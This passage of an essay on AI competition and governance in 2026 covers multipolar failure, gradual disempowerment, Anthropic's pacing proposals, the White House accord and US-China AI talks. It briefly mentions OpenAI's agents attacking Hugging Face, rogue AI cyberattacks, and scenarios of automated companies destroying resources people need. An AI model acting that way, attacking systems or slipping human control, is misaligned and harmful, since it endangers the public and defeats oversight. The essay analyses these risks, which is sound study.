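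Competition could also cause a disaster that nobody intended, even if no company has a DSA. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes such a disaster in a 2021 essay on what he calls multipolar failure. Companies hand more and more of their management to AI because those that don't are too slow to compete. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and their boards can no longer tell whether the business is good for people. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things people need to live, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

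Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of control in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and economies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, people lose much of their influence, and a country that kept humans in charge might fall behind its competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this among the catastrophic risks of AI and point out that it could happen even if every AI system did what its user wanted.

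A balance of power may make these problems worse, because each power has to keep up with the others. A balance can make agreements enforceable, but the rivals still have to agree to limit dangerous technology and to keep people in control of their institutions.

### The companies try to slow down

During 2026 the leading AI companies discussed such limits in public while continuing to compete. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, since a pause by one company achieves little if another takes its place. But if every company followed this rule and all were within weeks of each other in development, none would pause.

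By September Amodei thought the whole industry had to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) cites AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He wants each company to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if they could verify it.

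Supporters of racing often object that a slowdown would delay safety research too, because researchers need advanced systems to study. Amodei thinks that this argument was good in 2023 but that researchers can already learn plenty from current models. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan seems unlikely to gain that much time without China's agreement. Bauschard reports that he would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports him saying that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Using all of it would usually gain a year at most. The rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restrictions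 on chips and chipmaking equipment. These might lengthen the lead, but they would also give China less reason to agree.

Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators as well, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the idea. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it would make a balance of power harder to keep, because rivals would know less about how far ahead the leader was.

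Neither government welcomed the proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony and "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly when Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. According to The AI Daily Brief, employees of AI companies made a more modest request in an open letter, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI deliberately. Their request suggests that governments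 couldn't yet enforce a pace even if they agreed on one.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk little beyond its reputation.

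### A speed limit, and a six-week delay

Amodei asked for binding rules two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants rules for every frontier developer, since one careless company could endanger the public. Under his proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. An agency could also block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei doesn't say what those levels should be.

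If each 90-day wait delayed the next model by 90 days, two waits would use up a six-month lead over China. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. A rule that applied only to American companies would still narrow their lead, which may be why Amodei combines it with tighter controls on chips and on China's use of foreign data centres.

Anthropic also took some steps alone. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and began a trial in which any new model that advances the frontier must wait 14 days before helping to build its successors. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest competitor by three months, six weeks would be about half of that lead.

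This is better evidence of restraint than a promise, because Anthropic was giving up something of value before any law required it. But Amodei describes the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and the competition continued. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had both kept releasing their most advanced models, and that Anthropic released two more in November. Google had released four since mid-October.

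Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's precautions to attract staff and customers, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits that this works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the field. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the precautions don't justify the speed-up if even the best company's are far from adequate. An entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker worries instead that nobody would check regulators who had the power to stop AI, and that the largest companies would write the rules.

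### Washington and Beijing

In September the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. This is a much smaller first step than agreeing on a pace of AI development. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes closely matching statements from both governments, except that the Americans refer to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

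Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans for the talks on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Such exchanges could reduce accidents on both sides without requiring either to give up an advantage. The incident channel could also help keep either country from mistaking a rogue AI system's cyberattack for an act of war.

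Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they reached an understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general, quoting Xi as wanting closer coordination on AI safety and wanting AI to always remain under human control.

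Three days before the meeting, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres, and China objected. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. The United States was therefore discussing shared risks with China while trying to stay ahead of it. Analysts quoted in HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* thought Trump had gained little of substance from his three meetings with Xi that year.

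By the end of November, neither country had announced a limit on its own AI development or a way for the other to inspect it. Bessent said the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and it does little to preserve a balance of power. It might prevent a machine from starting a war by mistake, but a government with a decisive strategic advantage could still attack as long as a person gave the order.
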